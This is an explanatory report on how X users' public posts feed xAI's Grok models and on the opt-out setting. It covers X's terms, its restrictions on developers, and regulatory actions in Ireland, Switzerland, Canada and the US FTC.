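# X user data as training material for xAI's Grok models

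## What did the July 2024 setting allow, and what could users refuse?

X is a social network that was called Twitter until July 2023. Elon Musk, who bought it in 2022, also founded xAI, an AI company that makes Grok. Grok is a family of language models and the chatbot built on them. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk introduced Grok in November 2023 as part of a $16-a-month X subscription and advertised its live access to X posts as "a massive advantage over other models". X also lets xAI train Grok on people's public posts unless they turn this setting off. Many users learned of the setting only in late July 2024, when they found it already on.

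### Three routes from a post to Grok

If a user in Cork posts that the harbour road has flooded, the post can reach Grok through pre-training, fine-tuning or retrieval.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making a language model. A program runs an enormous collection of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token slightly more likely. The Cork post would supply a few dozen tokens, while Grok 4.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The post would therefore change the weights very little, and that change would be mixed in with the changes from everything else in the collection. Grok would not have a copy of the post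 to look up, because the model does not go back to its pre-training data once training ends, according to xAI's answers to consumers' questions (2025).

Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, selected set of data to shape how the model behaves. xAI might include the Cork post as an example of how people write in an emergency, or pair it with a question and a good answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights again, and a single post can have more influence because the set is smaller.

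Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Grok can search public posts before it answers, according to X's help page *About Grok*. If someone asks Grok the same evening whether the harbour road is open, and the search finds the Cork post, the text of the post goes into the model along with the question, and the answer may repeat the warning almost word for word. If the author deletes the post the next morning, later searches should no longer find it, but a model trained on the post would keep a trace of it.

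### Ten weeks without an opt-out

X first added AI training to its privacy policy in a version that took effect on 29 September 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Plans for AI on Collision Course With Latest US Privacy Laws* (2023). TechCrunch (2023) quoted the new sentence, which let X use the information it collects and publicly available information to "help train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". Alex Ivanovs, who tracks changes in tech companies' terms, had spotted the addition. Musk replied on X that the plan covered "just public data, not DMs or anything private". The policy sentence had no such limit, and Musk's remark was a weaker safeguard than a limit in the policy would have been.

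When Grok launched two months later, X reassured users on its help page, which Social Media Today later quoted, that Grok-1, the first model, "has not been pre-trained on X data (including public X posts)". X said xAI had pre-trained it on public internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and on data sets checked by human reviewers. The statement covered only Grok-1's pre-training and did not rule out using posts for fine-tuning or for later models. Grok's retrieval of live posts was already a selling point.

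On 7 May 2024, X began using its EU users' public posts to train Grok, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland's privacy regulator, supervises X because the company responsible for its EU users' data is in Dublin. In August 2024, the DPC took X to court over the training. No comparable date exists for when X began using the posts of users elsewhere. When X finally commented in public, it did not say when collection had begun, as TechSpot (2024) noted.

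X updated its help page only after it had started training on posts. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* compared two versions of the page. On 27 June, X wrote there only that it might train on Grok interactions, meaning what people type to Grok and what Grok answers. A month later, it had added "your X posts". So for at least seven weeks after 7 May, Europeans who checked the page would have read only about training on Grok interactions, while X was also training on posts.

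X introduced the opt-out for posts on 16 July. Halpin's Reuters report, *X agrees to not use some EU user data to train AI*, attributes this date to Judge Leonie Reynolds of the Irish High Court. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), by the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC), records that X gave the FDPIC the same date. MacRumors had guessed that the setting dated from around May, but the court's date is more reliable because the judge drew on X's own correspondence with the regulator. An older control over Grok interactions, which X mentioned in its public reply, may explain the confusion.

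Some users got the new control later than 16 July. RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data* reported from the hearing that X had admitted to the DPC that "a technical mistake" had kept the control from reaching all users at once. X also did not advertise it. According to the privacy group Noyb, whose complaint Fortune (2024) covered, many people seem to have found out from a viral post on 26 July. X's safety account replied the same day that all users could control whether Grok trained on their public posts, but did not explain why it had said nothing earlier.

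For the ten weeks from 7 May to 16 July, European users had no setting to opt out of the training. X's lawyers told the court that users still had a choice, because from the start they could object by making their accounts private or contacting the company. But people can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about, and making an account private means giving up the public audience most people post for. The lawyers' better argument was that X had so far trained on less than 0.001% of European users' public posts.

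The order of events matters because X cannot undo training as easily as it can stop it. A user who is late to switch off an unwanted advertising setting loses little, but posts used for training before an opt-out is available may already have altered a model, and opting out later does not reverse that. The DPC made a similar argument in court. It conceded that X had added safeguards but said that a "very significant number" of European users had not received them in time, according to Echo Live's *Irish watchdog takes Elon Musk's X to court*. The DPC also feared that X was about to release a new version of Grok trained on these posts.

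### The box and its wording

The control was a single ticked box. Its label began "Allow your posts as well as your interactions, inputs, and results with Grok" and named training and fine-tuning as the permitted uses. Because one box covered both kinds of data, users could not use it to exclude only their posts or only their Grok conversations from training. The word "training" was also broad enough to include pre-training, regardless of what X had said about Grok-1.

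X explained beneath the label that it might share users' interactions, inputs and results with "our service provider xAI". Read literally, that sentence covered Grok conversations but not posts. Yet xAI built the models, so any posts used for training had to reach it too. In July 2024 this meant a transfer between two companies under the same owner, since xAI didn't buy X until March 2025. Social Media Today thought X probably added a separate setting because its existing user agreement might not have covered that transfer.

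To find the box, a user had to open X in a web browser, choose "More", then "Settings and privacy", then "Privacy and safety", scroll to "Data sharing and personalization" and select "Grok". The mobile app had no such entry, although X promised one soon, according to Thurrott (2024). People who used X only on a phone therefore had to log in through a browser to refuse.

Only approved followers can read posts from protected accounts, and X did not train on those posts whether or not the box was ticked. Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* also made this point. The exemption covered posts but not conversations with Grok, so the owner of a protected account who talked to Grok still had reason to untick the box.

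### What unticking the box does

X and xAI both state that the user's choice governs future training. X says the setting applies to xAI's creation and fine-tuning of models. In its August 2026 summary, a disclosure about a model on the EU market, xAI states more directly that it does not train on X data from users who have opted out. This is a specific commitment, though self-reported.

X also lists exceptions to the opt-out. If a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on a Grok answer, X and xAI may train on that conversation. When someone uses a feature of X that runs on Grok, such as recommendations, the opt-out "does not prevent a deployed model from learning" through normal use. X does not explain what kind of learning it means. It could be a feed adapting to what a person clicks on, or a change to the model itself.

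The remaining limits follow mostly from how training works. Unticking the box cannot remove a post from an existing model, because the model holds no separate record of the post for xAI to delete. Roboin Blog's *How to turn off / opt out of having your posts used* (2026), a guide by a web developer who follows changes at X, warns that the setting affects only new models.

Opting out may not remove a post's influence even from a new model. xAI made Grok 4.6 by further training the weights of Grok 4.5. If the Cork user had opted out after xAI pre-trained Grok 4.5 but before it made Grok 4.6, the newer model would still have inherited whatever the flood post had contributed, even if xAI had kept the post out of all the newer model's data sets. Only a model that xAI trains from scratch on data without the post would be free of its influence. It is also unclear when xAI checks the setting. X's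 help page does not make clear whether a post collected in March would be left out of a training run in May if its author opted out in April.

Grok can also still search a user's public posts after they opt out. X describes this search separately from training and offers the opt-out only for training. The only step that X says will keep posts out of Grok's answers is protecting the account. Grok could therefore quote a user's post after they untick the box without breaching the setting. For many users this is probably the most surprising limit, because they can see a quotation in an answer but not a change in a model's weights.

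Users have less control over copies that other people make. The setting applies to an account, so if a neighbour pastes the flood warning into their own post, the neighbour's setting should decide whether xAI may train on it. If someone pastes it into a conversation with Grok, it becomes part of that person's input. These are inferences from how the setting works, since X's help page does not address either case. Roboin Blog points out that people also repost material on other websites and download images to train their own AI. It adds that X uses a robots.txt file to ask outside crawlers to stay away, but that compliance is voluntary and those crawlers cannot read a user's opt-out. xAI also runs a crawler that collects public web pages. xAI says the crawler respects websites' instructions not to train on their content, but a website that hosts a copy cannot pass on the choice the original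 author made on X.

### The setting in late 2026

X still offers the opt-out, which now covers more data. Its label now refers to "your public data" rather than the earlier "your posts". X defines public data as public posts, data about them such as engagement and reposts, public Spaces (live audio conversations) and public profiles, including the bio and display name. X says it may share this data with xAI to train "Grok and other generative AI models".

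X has removed its reassurance about Grok-1's pre-training, which did not cover later models, from the help page. X now says there only that xAI pre-trained Grok on publicly available sources and on data sets checked by human reviewers. In its training summary, xAI lists X posts among the text used to pre-train Grok 4.5, and X images, videos and audio clips among the other material. By 2026, X posts were reaching Grok by all three routes.

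The default has not changed. Saltman's guide *How to Opt Out of Grok and xAI Data Training*, online in November 2026, shows three boxes, all ticked by default. It comes from a company that sells a tool for deleting posts and chats. One box permits training, another lets X personalize Grok for the user, and the last lets Grok remember earlier conversations. Only the training box affects how models are made. Around the time X changed its terms in January 2026, rumours circulated that it had abolished the opt-out. X told Roboin Blog that users could still control how Grok uses their public posts.

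The same default appears to apply everywhere. X mentions no regional exception on its help page. The Swiss commissioner found in March 2025 that X used posts by default in Switzerland and offered the same opt-out in the EU. X's lasting promise to the Irish court does not change this for newer posts, because it covers only EU data from 7 May to 1 August 2024, which X's lawyer said the company had deleted, The Journal (2024) reported. The evidence for the EU is older than the rest, and X could have changed the default there since March 2025 without announcing it.

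Some users find the box greyed out and, according to Roboin Blog, can change it once they have entered a date of birth. The blog speculates that X treats people of unknown age as possible minors and keeps them opted out, in line with a British code on children's privacy. Grok's own website and app have a separate switch called "Improve the model". As of May 2025, xAI warned that people in some regions outside the EU and the UK could not refuse training on their conversations if they used the website or app without logging in.

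The menu entry on X is now called "Grok & Third-party Collaborators", a longer name than in 2024. The collaborators are companies other than xAI. X added them to its privacy policy in November 2024. None of the three boxes in Saltman's guide mentions them.

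## Who may train on X posts under X's own terms?

X's published terms show how a third-party collaborator could get permission to train on posts. Three documents matter most. The terms of service give X rights over what users post. The privacy policy explains what X does with users' data and who it shares the data with. The developer agreement binds anyone who uses X's programming interface (API), which lets software request posts in bulk. Large data customers sign a fourth document, the Master License Agreement.

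| Document | Parties | Position on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Users and X | X may use posts to train its models and may pass its rights to others |
| Privacy policy | X, addressing its users | X may train its own models; outside companies that receive data may train theirs unless the user opts out |
| Developer agreement | X and developers who use the API | Developers may not train foundation or frontier models |
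| Master License Agreement | X and large data customers | Customers may not use posts for AI |

### What users grant to X

In October 2024, X announced new terms of service and a new privacy policy, both effective from 15 November. Users had long given X a broad licence to use, copy and adapt their posts. X added that this licence covers "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Tech.co's *Musk Sneaks in X AI Training Clause*. The addition removed most of the doubt about whether the older licence covered AI training.

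Users still own their posts, and X's licence is non-exclusive, so they can give others the same permission. The person in Cork who posted the flood warning could offer the same text to a newspaper or a rival AI company. X does not own the copyright, so it could not object on that basis. X pays nothing for its licence. Its terms describe access to the service as "sufficient compensation", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

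X may also sublicense posts, meaning it can pass its permission on to other companies. In November 2024, xAI was a separate company from X. The new wording about AI, which drew headlines, mentioned "our" models, which read literally meant X's own. xAI's right to train Grok on posts therefore probably rested more on X's power to sublicense than on that wording.

Tech.co also told users in its headline that they could not opt out. That is true of the licence, which everyone who accepts the terms grants in full, but misleading about training, because the July 2024 opt-out setting remained in place and X still says it honours it. Through the setting, X promises not to use part of a permission it already holds, and under the contract it could withdraw that promise without asking users for anything more.

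X's privacy policy allows collaborating companies that receive user data from X to use it "for their own independent purposes", including to train AI models, if the user has not opted out. Fortune (2024) compared this to Reddit's licensing of data to outside companies and noted that X had not made clear how to opt out.

### Did users agree?

X announced the new terms in a pop-up with a button marked "Got it". *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) reviews an October 2026 ruling on whether clicking the button bound a user to those terms. The user, Chen, who had no lawyer, had sued X in New York over a terminated account, and X wanted to move the case to Texas under the new terms. Chen had clicked the button on 21 October 2024. The court held that X had reasonably communicated the terms and sent the case to Texas.

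The ruling concerned where Chen could sue, but its reasoning would also apply to the AI licence, which came in the same update. Goldman, who teaches internet law, is less convinced than the court because nothing in the pop-up told users that "Got it" meant "I agree". He suspects a competent lawyer could have made a stronger argument from this.

A week later, a California court refused to enforce the arbitration clause in xAI's terms against a Grok subscriber named Rose. xAI had put its notice of the terms at the bottom of a sign-up page, and Rose had no reason to read past the second button. That case was about Grok's website. A New York court viewed X's sign-up page more favourably, which had a link to the terms near the "Create My Account" button. If a user persuaded a court to disregard the 2024 update, the user would probably still have accepted an earlier version of X's terms on joining.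 X would then have to rely on the older, general licence, which doesn't explicitly mention AI training.

### What X changed in 2026

X revised the terms of service twice in 2026. The first revision took effect on 15 January. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) summarised it in advance, stating that users are responsible for the content they post and create, including "prompts, outputs, and/or information obtained" on X. If the Cork user asks Grok to draft a complaint about the harbour authority and the draft is defamatory, X can now point to a term that makes the user responsible for it.

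Counting prompts and outputs as a user's content also makes it clearer that the licence to copy, publish and train on content covers them. The 2024 terms referred to "any Content you provide" without naming prompts or outputs, as CryptoSlate pointed out. CryptoSlate's headline presents the change as a right to share private AI chats with everyone. The licence may be that broad, but this is not evidence that X publishes private chats or plans to. The revision changed little about training in practice, since X had named Grok interactions in its training setting from the start.

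The second revision took effect on 9 October 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change on AI training. X added that users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf, but most of the revision concerns lawsuits. Users outside the EU, the UK and four other European countries must sue in Texas, or go to arbitration if a court will not enforce that rule. X also extended the dispute rules to its corporate affiliates, and ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* lists xAI among them. ConductAtlas summarises companies' terms with an AI model, so its account is weaker evidence than the contract itself. By its summary, users subject to the Texas rule have only one year to bring a federal claim. The terms also rule out class actions, so a user who objected to Grok's training would have to sue alone over posts worth very little individually.

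The training licence itself survived both revisions. ConductAtlas reproduces the clause in a 2026 copy, where the models may be "generative or another type".

X also kept both AI provisions of the privacy policy. In May 2026 Dr_Jeff, a contributor to ToS;DR, a project that annotates online terms, recorded the 2023 sentence about training X's own models (*Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, 2026). The policy also still contains the collaborators clause, and ConductAtlas tells users to refuse through a setting called "Data sharing with business partners". But X's menu places "Third-party Collaborators" beside Grok. Anyone who wants to refuse both xAI and outside companies would do best to switch off both controls.

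### What X forbids outside developers

On 4 June 2025, X barred developers from using its API or content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Vidonne (2025) reported the date in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, written for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in online contracts. She thought X probably wanted to keep the competitive value of posts for its own models, and might sell access through exclusive deals. X gives no reason in the clause, so both motives are conjecture, though the exception for Grok fits the first.

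The ban was still in X's developer agreement when it was last updated on 17 October 2025 (X, 2025). It covers "X Content", which includes posts, profile information and anything else that X makes available through the API or by other authorised means, along with copies and derivative works. A developer therefore can't escape the ban by having a contractor rewrite or label the posts first.

X doesn't define "foundation model" or "frontier model". A foundation model is usually a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. If a university team used API posts to train a small program that only recognised flood reports, the clause would probably not apply. The clause also doesn't mention retrieval. An outside chatbot could look up the Cork post through the API and use it in an answer without training on it, provided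 X had approved that use and the developer followed the other rules.

X's plain-language guide, the *Developer Guidelines*, is stricter than the agreement. A copy from late November 2026 lists training any AI or machine-learning model on X data as prohibited "except for Grok". Under that wording, the university team's flood detector would break the rules. The agreement is the binding document, so the team would have the better legal argument, but X could still end its access for any reason.

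Grok's exemption appears in X's *Restricted use cases*, a set of rules that developers accept along with the agreement, and not in the ban itself. The last sentence of those rules repeats the ban "with the exception of Grok" and qualifies it with "at this time", which leaves X free to exempt others later.

X kept its ban on training, in the same words, in the contract for the pay-per-use plan it introduced for small developers in April 2026. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes the change of plan. Developers who buy more API credits can read and display more posts, but they still may not train on them.

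Companies that pay for the largest data packages face a broader restriction. In its Master License Agreement, X bars them from using posts for "machine learning or Artificial Intelligence", with training and fine-tuning as examples. Read literally, this includes retrieval, which the ordinary developer agreement does not prohibit. X and each customer also sign an order that describes the approved use, but the agreement overrides any conflicting approval, so a signed order describing a training project would not lift the ban.

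X can forbid outsiders to train on posts while telling users that outsiders may do so, because the collaborators clause gives no company any rights. In that clause, X warns users that it may share their data with companies that train AI, and offers them a way to refuse. A company that wants to train still needs a separate deal with X, on different terms from the standard contracts. X can offer such a deal because users have given it a licence that it may pass on to others. A user's opt-out should keep their data out of the deal, though users cannot check this directly.

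### Can X enforce the ban?

X can enforce its terms against developers it has a contract with by suspending their access without notice and auditing their records, normally once a year. When the contract ends, the developer must delete every copy of the material and, if X asks, provide proof within ten business days. X has not said whether a model trained on posts counts as a derivative work that the developer must also delete. Training on posts is also hard to detect, because a finished model contains no list of the posts used to train it.

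Scrapers are harder to control because they copy posts from public web pages with automated software and don't need the API. Posts collected this way may fall outside the developer agreement's definition of X Content, because X did not authorise the means of collection. X must then rely on its terms of service, and a US court has cast doubt on how far those terms can restrict copying.

In 2023, X sued Bright Data, which sells scraping tools and scraped data, alleging that it had broken X's terms and competed unfairly. On 9 May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in Northern California dismissed the whole case but let X file an amended complaint. He wrote that the copying of public data from social media "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act", as quoted in Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024).

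The ruling was based on preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, while copyright is federal. Courts usually ask whether a state claim merely duplicates a right under the Copyright Act or contains some "extra element". They disagree on whether a contractual promise counts as one, according to Skadden's *District court adopts broad view of copyright preemption in data scraping case* (2024). Alsup asked instead whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the aims of federal copyright law, and concluded that it would.

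A central reason for this conclusion was that X did not own the posts. In US law, a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue over copying, and X was neither. If its terms could stop everyone else from copying public posts, X would gain much of an owner's power over work that belongs to its users. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Alsup also drew on an earlier appeal ruling about LinkedIn. The judges in that case had warned that platforms could create "information monopolies" if they alone decided who might collect public data that they did not own.

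The judge's other concern was material that nobody owns under copyright law, such as likes, user names and short comments. Nobody owns the fact that a road has flooded, for example, and a post that only states it may be too slight for copyright protection. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, questioned why copyright law should override a contract about material it does not cover at all. The objection is serious, but it does not affect the argument about posts that users own.

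Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* noted that the decision could weaken terms that forbid scraping for AI training data. A rival lab that scraped X would then mainly risk copyright claims from the people who wrote the posts, few of whom would sue over a sentence or two. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Skadden called this one arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. The ruling also fits the developer agreement less well, because a developer makes its promise in exchange for access to X's own systems, whereas X's terms of service purport to bind the public at large.

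The fixed damages in X's November 2024 terms address a different legal problem. Another judge of the same federal court had dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that had scraped public posts, because the losses X claimed came from what the group had published. Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, linked the new clause to that defeat. A sum fixed in advance would spare X from having to prove how much money it lost from the scraping.

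The clause applies to anyone who breaks the terms by requesting, viewing or accessing more than a million posts within 24 hours. It sets damages of $15,000 per million posts, and ConductAtlas shows the same rate in its 2026 copy. A lab that scraped 10 million posts a day would owe $150,000 a day, or $4.5 million after 30 days, whether or not it trained a model on them. A lab that took 900,000 posts a day would collect 27 million over the same period and owe nothing under this clause, though X could still sue it for breaking the terms. Alsup's objection applies to the fixed damages too, because X can't collect them if federal copyright law displaces its contract claim.

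## Have privacy regulators accepted this use of posts?

X's licence over posts settles the contract and copyright question, but X must also comply with EU privacy law. The flood warning from Cork is personal data, because X knows whose account it came from. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. If X relied on consent, which is one such basis, the training box would start out unticked, and X could train only on posts by people who ticked it. A company that trains by default needs a different basis, usually "legitimate interest", which lets it use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

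In 2024, European regulators had not agreed whether legitimate interest could be a legal basis for AI training. On 4 September that year, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators coordinate, for an opinion on questions including how to assess the legal basis a company relies on when it trains a model. The Board replied in December with what heise's *Suspected GDPR violations* calls a three-stage test. The opinion covers AI models in general and does not rule on X.

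### The three-step test applied to X posts

The glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) lists the three elements of the legitimate interests test. The company, or a third party, must have a legitimate interest. The use of the data must be necessary for that interest. The company must weigh the interest against the rights of the people affected, particularly if they are children.

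X would probably pass the first step, because building a better chatbot is a lawful commercial aim. xAI makes Grok and X only supplies the posts, but a third party's interest also counts.

X would find it harder to show that training on posts is necessary. X says xAI pre-trained the first Grok model without X posts, so they can't be necessary for making language models in general. X would need a narrower purpose, such as training a model to handle current slang and the way people argue online. It would also have to explain why retrieval, which gives Grok fresh posts without training, is not enough. X told the Irish High Court that it had used a tiny share of European posts. This suggests a small intrusion, but a company that needs so few posts could also choose ones without personal details or ask users for permission.

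The balancing step depends heavily on when X used the posts. In X's favour, users chose to publish them, and one post changes a model very little. But under the GDPR's preamble, people's reasonable expectations also count, and someone who posted about a flood in 2014 could hardly have expected to help train a chatbot. An opt-out partly meets that objection if people know about it before training starts. X's case is therefore weakest for the ten weeks in 2024 when European users had no such setting.

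Posts about other people are a problem in any period. Suppose the Cork user had added that Mrs Murphy at number four was stuck upstairs without her insulin. Mrs Murphy may not have an X account, and the setting gives her no way to refuse. Her diabetes is also health data, one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly. The law makes an exception for sensitive facts that people have plainly made public about themselves, but a neighbour published this one. A legitimate interest alone would not justify training on that sentence, and X would have to find such sentences among millions of harmless ones.

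### The Irish court case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court in August 2024, before any of this guidance existed. It used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a use of data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC had never used that power before, and it said no other regulator acting as a company's lead EU authority had taken such a step.

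X said publicly that the order was overbroad and singled it out. In court it called the order "draconian", denied any breach of the GDPR and argued that the order would stop it from running the platform in Europe, The Journal reported. The complaint about breadth had some force, because the DPC wanted power to halt the use of personal data for developing or refining any machine-learning system X used, which could include the software that ranks posts or catches spam. X had a weaker case that it was singled out. The DPC told the court that X had refused to stop the training or delay the next version of Grok, and such a refusal would leave the regulator few options besides going to court.

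Judge Leonie Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent, because X's safeguards had come late and had not reached all users at once. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data. On 4 September it made that promise permanent, and the judge struck out the case with the DPC's consent, so she never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

The DPC's statement of 8 August limits X's promise to personal data in EU users' public posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The promise also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the GDPR too. The DPC's September statement says that X will keep to "the terms of the undertaking" permanently and refers back to the August text. X must therefore never use that data for Grok, but the promise does not cover posts it collected later. heise wrote that X had agreed to suspend the use of European citizens' data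 for AI training, "at least temporarily", but left out the dates, so the promise sounds broader in its report.

The DPC and The Journal both describe a promise about data, and neither mentions models. X said it had deleted the posts, but deleting them would not undo any training that xAI had already completed. The judge thought the data was already being used to train Grok, though she was unsure which version.

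### The complaints and the inquiry

Noyb thought the August promise was inadequate. It filed complaints in nine EU countries, arguing that X needed users' consent, and accused Ireland's DPC of being unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully. Complaints like these generally go to the DPC because it is X's lead regulator in the EU, but filing them in other countries gives those countries' regulators a stake in its decision.

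Noyb's criticism was fair in one respect, because the DPC's court case was about missing safeguards and urgency, and X could end it without defending its legal basis. If the court had required consent, X could not have trained Grok on the posts of people who never open the settings menu, who are probably most users.

On 11 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a formal inquiry into X's Irish company to determine whether X had lawfully processed the personal data in European users' public posts to train Grok, and whether it had been open enough about doing so. The announcement does not limit the inquiry to the summer of 2024, so it covers more than X's promise to the court did.

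A finding against X could have far more serious consequences for the company than the court case did. Under the GDPR, the DPC can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change or stop what it is doing. If the DPC finds in X's favour, other platforms would take it to mean that they may train on public posts by default if they offer a workable way to refuse.

### Switzerland and Canada

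The Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, closed its preliminary investigation on 20 March 2025, three weeks before the DPC opened its inquiry. It concluded that X met Swiss data protection law by offering the opt-out, and added that users share responsibility for using the settings available to them. During the investigation, X appointed a representative in Switzerland.

The outcome of the Swiss investigation is the clearest approval X has had from a privacy regulator, but it doesn't carry over well to the EU. The investigation was informal, and the regulator relied on information that X supplied. Swiss law is also more permissive than the GDPR. It generally lets private companies use data that people have made public unless they object, and an opt-out fits that rule almost exactly. The GDPR requires a company to justify its use of the data even if no one has objected.

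In 2025, Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating X's use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. Canadian privacy law relies more on consent than Swiss law does, so the Swiss reasoning would be of limited help to X there.

### Grok Bot and other people's data

In November 2026, the DPC intervened again, over X's AI agent, Grok Bot. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, often with access to the user's other accounts. The DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information that Grok Bot had gathered about other people, and X confirmed that it had suspended this training, according to a POLITICO report relayed in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

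The headline of Gerke's German report *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* first states that Irish regulators had stopped Grok's training, then limits the claim to third parties' data. The pause did not cover X users' public posts.

An agent makes Mrs Murphy's problem much worse. Whoever writes a public post has at least chosen to publish it. If the Cork user let an agent read their messages to plan a week's appointments, it could come across a sister's account of her medical tests. The sister wrote to one person and doesn't know an agent is reading, so an opt-out is useless to her.

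On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in general terms that training AI models on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR" (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Several companies had planned to train on data that their agents drew from private messages, and the DPC said they had now committed not to. Some had made similar commitments about special category data, such as health records.

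The DPC did not name these companies. X may be one of them, given the timing, but the details don't fully match. The companies in the statement had planned such training and promised not to do it, whereas POLITICO reported that X had already trained on the data, and X confirmed only a suspension.

In the same statement, the DPC reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraged them to learn how each company's opt-out works. It would probably have gone further if it shared Noyb's view that all such training needs consent. The DPC seems to treat private messages as off limits but to tolerate opt-outs for at least some other data, which may include public posts. This is an inference from general advice, and it doesn't settle whether X's own training was lawful.

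### What the American order covers

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so X does not need to show a legal basis for training on Americans' posts. But X is under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, because of Twitter's conduct before Musk bought it. In 2011, after hackers had broken into its systems, Twitter accepted an order not to mislead users about how it protected their private information. The FTC later said Twitter had broken that order by targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. In 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a stricter order, which runs until 2042, as the privacy research group EPIC (2026) notes.

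The 2022 order requires X to run a privacy and security programme, which an outside assessor must check every two years. Before X introduces a product or practice that poses a material risk to people's information, it must write a review describing how it will use the information, what it will tell users, whether it will ask for consent and which third parties will receive the data. The order also bars X from misrepresenting how much control users have over their information.

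The FTC's privacy order on Twitter mostly does not oversee the flow of posts into xAI's models, although Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) presents it as federal oversight of both posts and Grok conversations. The order protects "Covered Information", which excludes anything "that a User intends to make public" through the service, such as the Cork flood warning. Private conversations with Grok should be covered, as should direct messages and probably posts from protected accounts. If X falsely told users that unticking the box kept their Grok conversations out of training, the FTC could seek penalties under the order. For the same false statement about public posts, it would probably have to bring a new case under its general powers.

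### X's petition to end the order

X first asked a court to end the FTC's order in July 2023, in a federal case in California. The Justice Department called the request meritless. On 15 May 2026, X Corp. filed its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it by 31 December.

X argues that the order punishes a company that no longer exists. Musk replaced Twitter's leadership, and an outside assessor approved by the FTC found no material breach in the two years to May 2025. X also argues that other privacy laws, including the GDPR, already require much of the same work, and that it has spent nearly $17 million on compliance since 2022. It says that under President Biden, the FTC misused the order by demanding the names of journalists whom Musk had allowed to read Twitter's internal messages.

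X also relies on a California appeal court's January 2026 ruling that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed the use of contact details for advertising. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case on a narrower point, whether the plaintiff was entitled to sue. The ruling matters for AI because X's disclosure that it trains on users' information also began as a sentence in the privacy policy. If a sentence like that makes a use of data fair, X faces little risk under American deception law over Grok.

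X's newest argument is that the order takes engineers away from building AI and so weakens the United States in its competition with China. X cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC has already acted on that instruction once, cancelling an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The law firm Reed Smith dates that decision to 22 December.

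Rytr is a poor precedent for X. The Rytr order banned an AI service, and the FTC's Republican commissioners opposed it from the start. The order against X bans no AI product, and both Republican commissioners voted for it in 2022. X's petition names no model or feature that the order has delayed. The cost figures also do little to support X's case. According to a comment by 15 civil society groups, published by Check My Ads (2026), about $15.6 million of the total went on lawyers and auditors and roughly $1 million on staff time. Staff time, the part that could have gone into building AI, is about 6% of the total.

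### Support and opposition

The FTC received nearly 80 public comments on X's petition, according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026). Former attorney general Bill Barr supported X, complaining that the FTC had "weaponized" its privacy enforcement. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* reported that a coalition of about a dozen states led by Iowa made a similar case and pointed to the FTC's questions about journalists. Those questions are X's best evidence that the FTC overreached. The civil society groups answer that X had let outsiders into systems holding user data, which the order entitles the FTC to ask about. That explains why the FTC would ask who had access, but it is less clear why the agency needed to know X's purpose in letting journalists in.

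The groups include EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. In *EFF and Allies*, Budington (2026) sets out the foundation's objection that a company should not escape its privacy duties by changing its name. The order expressly binds Twitter's "successors", which makes X's argument that it is a new company hard to defend. The main precedent X cites for that argument is an order against the publisher of Superman comics, but the groups say the FTC ended that order because it was 35 years old, not because the publisher had changed owners.

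On AI, the groups reach the opposite conclusion to X's. They say that a company building AI models has more reason to collect personal data than one that only sells advertising, so it needs closer supervision. They also cite the Irish inquiry as evidence that the GDPR is no substitute for the order. They go too far in treating X's alleged lack of valid GDPR consent as settling whether it acted lawfully. The GDPR does not always require consent, and the DPC opened its inquiry to answer that question.

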